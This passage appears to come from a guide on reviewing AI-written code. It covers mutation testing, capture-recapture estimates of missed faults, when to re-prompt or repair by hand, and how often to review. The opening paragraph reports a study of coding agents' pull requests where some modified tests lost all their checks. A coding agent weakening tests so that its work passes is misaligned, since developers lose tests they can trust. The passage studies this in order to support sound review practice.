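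It is hard to say how often agents weaken tests in practice. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) analysed 114,134 merged pull requests from Java projects. Of the test methods modified in agents' pull requests, 0.79% lost all their explicit checks, compared with 0.49% in human pull requests. These cases were concentrated in a few projects, and some may just have moved the checks to another method. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than people do, and they didn't measure subtler changes, such as replacing 1,800 with a wrong number.

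New tests can also be weak from the start. Coverage, the share of the code that tests run, is a poor measure of test quality because a test can run a line without checking its result.

Mutation testing measures whether tests detect faults. A person or a tool plants one small fault, called a mutant, in a copy of the program, such as changing `<=` to `<`, and runs all the tests. If any test fails, the tests have detected the mutant. If they all pass, either no test checks that behaviour or the change doesn't affect it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reviews research that found that the ability to detect mutants correlates with the ability to detect real faults, while coverage is only weakly related to a test suite's effectiveness once its size is taken into account.

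In an extreme example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), researchers replaced the whole body of a method that processes emails with `return 0`. GPT-5.4's tests still passed because they used messages that the method should ignore, for which the correct result is also 0. A better test would have used unread messages and checked that the method marked them as read.

In the shop program, a reviewer could make `view_cart()` return an empty list, or raise the address limit from 100 to 1,000. Suppose they plant 20 mutants like these in the changed methods. Two don't change the program's behaviour, and the tests catch 12 of the other 18, so the mutation score is 12/18, or 67%. The six surviving mutants are more useful than the score because each one shows the reviewer behaviour that needs a test.

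In the research on generated tests, even well-known projects' own tests missed many of the mutants planted in recently changed code, catching 59% in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the classes work together. The tests for `Coupon` and `EcommerceApp` can catch every mutant in each class while the two classes still interpret 10 differently.

### How many faults are left?

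If two people review the program separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Biologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults in the shop and the other finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10 faults, or 60%. If they found 60% of all the faults, the total is 12/0.6 = 20. The general formula is

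N = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found and *m* is the overlap. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, which leaves an estimated 4.

With numbers this small, one match changes the estimate a lot. If only 5 faults had been found by both reviewers, the estimate would be 24 in all, with 7 still to be found. A corrected version, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) attributes to Chapman, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. It gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1 ≈ 19.4, and it still produces an estimate when the reviewers find none of the same faults.

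Both versions still have the main problem, which is that they assume every fault is equally easy to find. Suppose the shop has 20 ordinary faults, which the reviewers find as above, and 10 delocalised faults that both miss. The missed faults don't affect any number in the formula, so the estimate is still 20, and the reviewers think 4 faults remain when there are actually 14.

The estimate is still too low if the reviewers occasionally find a delocalised fault. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding each one, they find about 13 and 11 faults on average, with an overlap of 6.1, and the formula gives about 23 faults instead of 30. When the same faults are hard for both reviewers to find, their findings overlap more than the formula assumes, and a large overlap makes it look as if few faults remain.

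Capture-recapture can greatly underestimate how many faults reviewers miss, as the AI reviews of Django patches by Shen and colleagues show. From the wrong patches that Opus and Haiku rejected, it would estimate 29 × 27 / 22 ≈ 36 wrong patches in total, with 2 missed by both models, but they actually missed 21.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on requirements documents with a known number of defects, which NASA professionals had inspected. With these human reviewers, the estimates also tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For larger groups, the paper recommends a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. The size of the error may differ for code.

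An estimate of remaining faults from two reviewers is best treated as a minimum, so a low estimate such as 1 is a poor reason to stop looking. An estimate of 20 is still a good reason to continue.

### Another prompt, a repair by hand or a fresh start?

After the review, the user has to decide how to repair each fault. Prompting the model again makes most sense when the user can name the fault, the correct behaviour and the affected callers. Repairing by hand is often better for a small change that the user understands. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes an early study of agents doing office and everyday tasks, in which some participants preferred to correct minor errors in a document themselves rather than make the agent redo the work.

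A reviewer can make a rough estimate of whether prompting again or repairing a fault by hand is quicker. If each attempt, including checking the result, takes *c* minutes and succeeds with probability *s*, prompting takes an average of *c*/*s* minutes per repaired fault, as long as *s* stays the same. With 10 minutes per attempt and a 45% chance of success, that is about 22 minutes, so a five-minute repair by hand is clearly quicker. *s* is probably lower after two or three failed prompts, which strengthens the case for repairing by hand.

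| Fault in the shop | Sensible choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing limit of 100 characters | By hand | The accepted version contains the correct line |
| Coupon returns 10 instead of 0.10 | By hand | The change is one line, once the user has decided which form all classes should use |
| Moved `add_to_cart()` | Another prompt | An agent can restore the method and check every caller |
| Second list of items in `User` | Another prompt that says which list to keep | Several methods have to change together |
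| `Order` still fails after three repairs | A fresh start for `Order` alone | Its contract is clear, and the rest of the shop is worth keeping |

Starting fresh has mainly helped weaker models with short functions, so the choice to do it rests more on judgement than on evidence. Before regenerating a class, the user should write down what the calling code relies on it to do and keep the tests that use it. If the accepted version of the class was sound, restoring it and adding the new feature again may be safer. Regenerating the whole shop program makes sense only if its basic structure is wrong, for example if no class reliably holds the contents of a cart.

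### After every round or at milestones?

A lot of damage can build up in a program if a reviewer waits twenty rounds to check it. Cuadron and Gupta measured a 12% risk per round that Claude Opus 5.5 breaks something. If the rounds are independent, the chance that nothing breaks is about 53% over five rounds (0.88⁵) and about 8% over twenty.

Reviewers who read every change after every round may stop paying attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approvals of human code in the same projects fell over the same period. These results are consistent with review becoming a habit, but some reviewers may have learned which changes were safe.

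Many developers would prefer something in between. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted this only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review. The sample is small, and the survey measured what developers prefer rather than which timing finds the most faults.

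Zhou and colleagues tested timing more directly. They calculated when a check would save more time than it took, given how often the agent made mistakes and how long it would take to find each mistake and redo the work. In their model, checks come closer together after unreliable steps and further apart after reliable ones. In an experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. They finished 13.5% faster with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. None of the tasks involved programming, where a fault may be much harder to see at a glance.

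Hedwig is a coding agent that tries to learn from a developer's past decisions when to involve them. It scores each proposed change using features such as its size, how much code it could affect and whether the developer has rejected similar changes. Depending on the score, it makes the change silently, makes it but marks it for later inspection, or stops to ask. The developer can also set fixed rules, such as never editing a certain folder.

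The test of Hedwig used 11 edits in two small tasks, with fictional developers. For a cautious developer, Claude Opus 4.7 classified four edits as needing approval. Hedwig requested approval for all four and made two unnecessary requests, while Claude Code, with the developer's preferences in its instruction file, requested approval for only two of the four. For a more trusting developer, Hedwig requested approval four times when no request was necessary. Each set-up ran only once, so the result is little more than a demonstration.

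A reasonable compromise is to run the type checker and the accepted tests after every round, and to follow the full procedure when a feature is finished or before anyone merges the code. The reviewer should also inspect the code involved after a contract changes or after a third failed repair of the same fault. In the shop example, the reviewer would then have checked the callers of `add_to_cart()` in the round that moved it, when only one call needed correcting.
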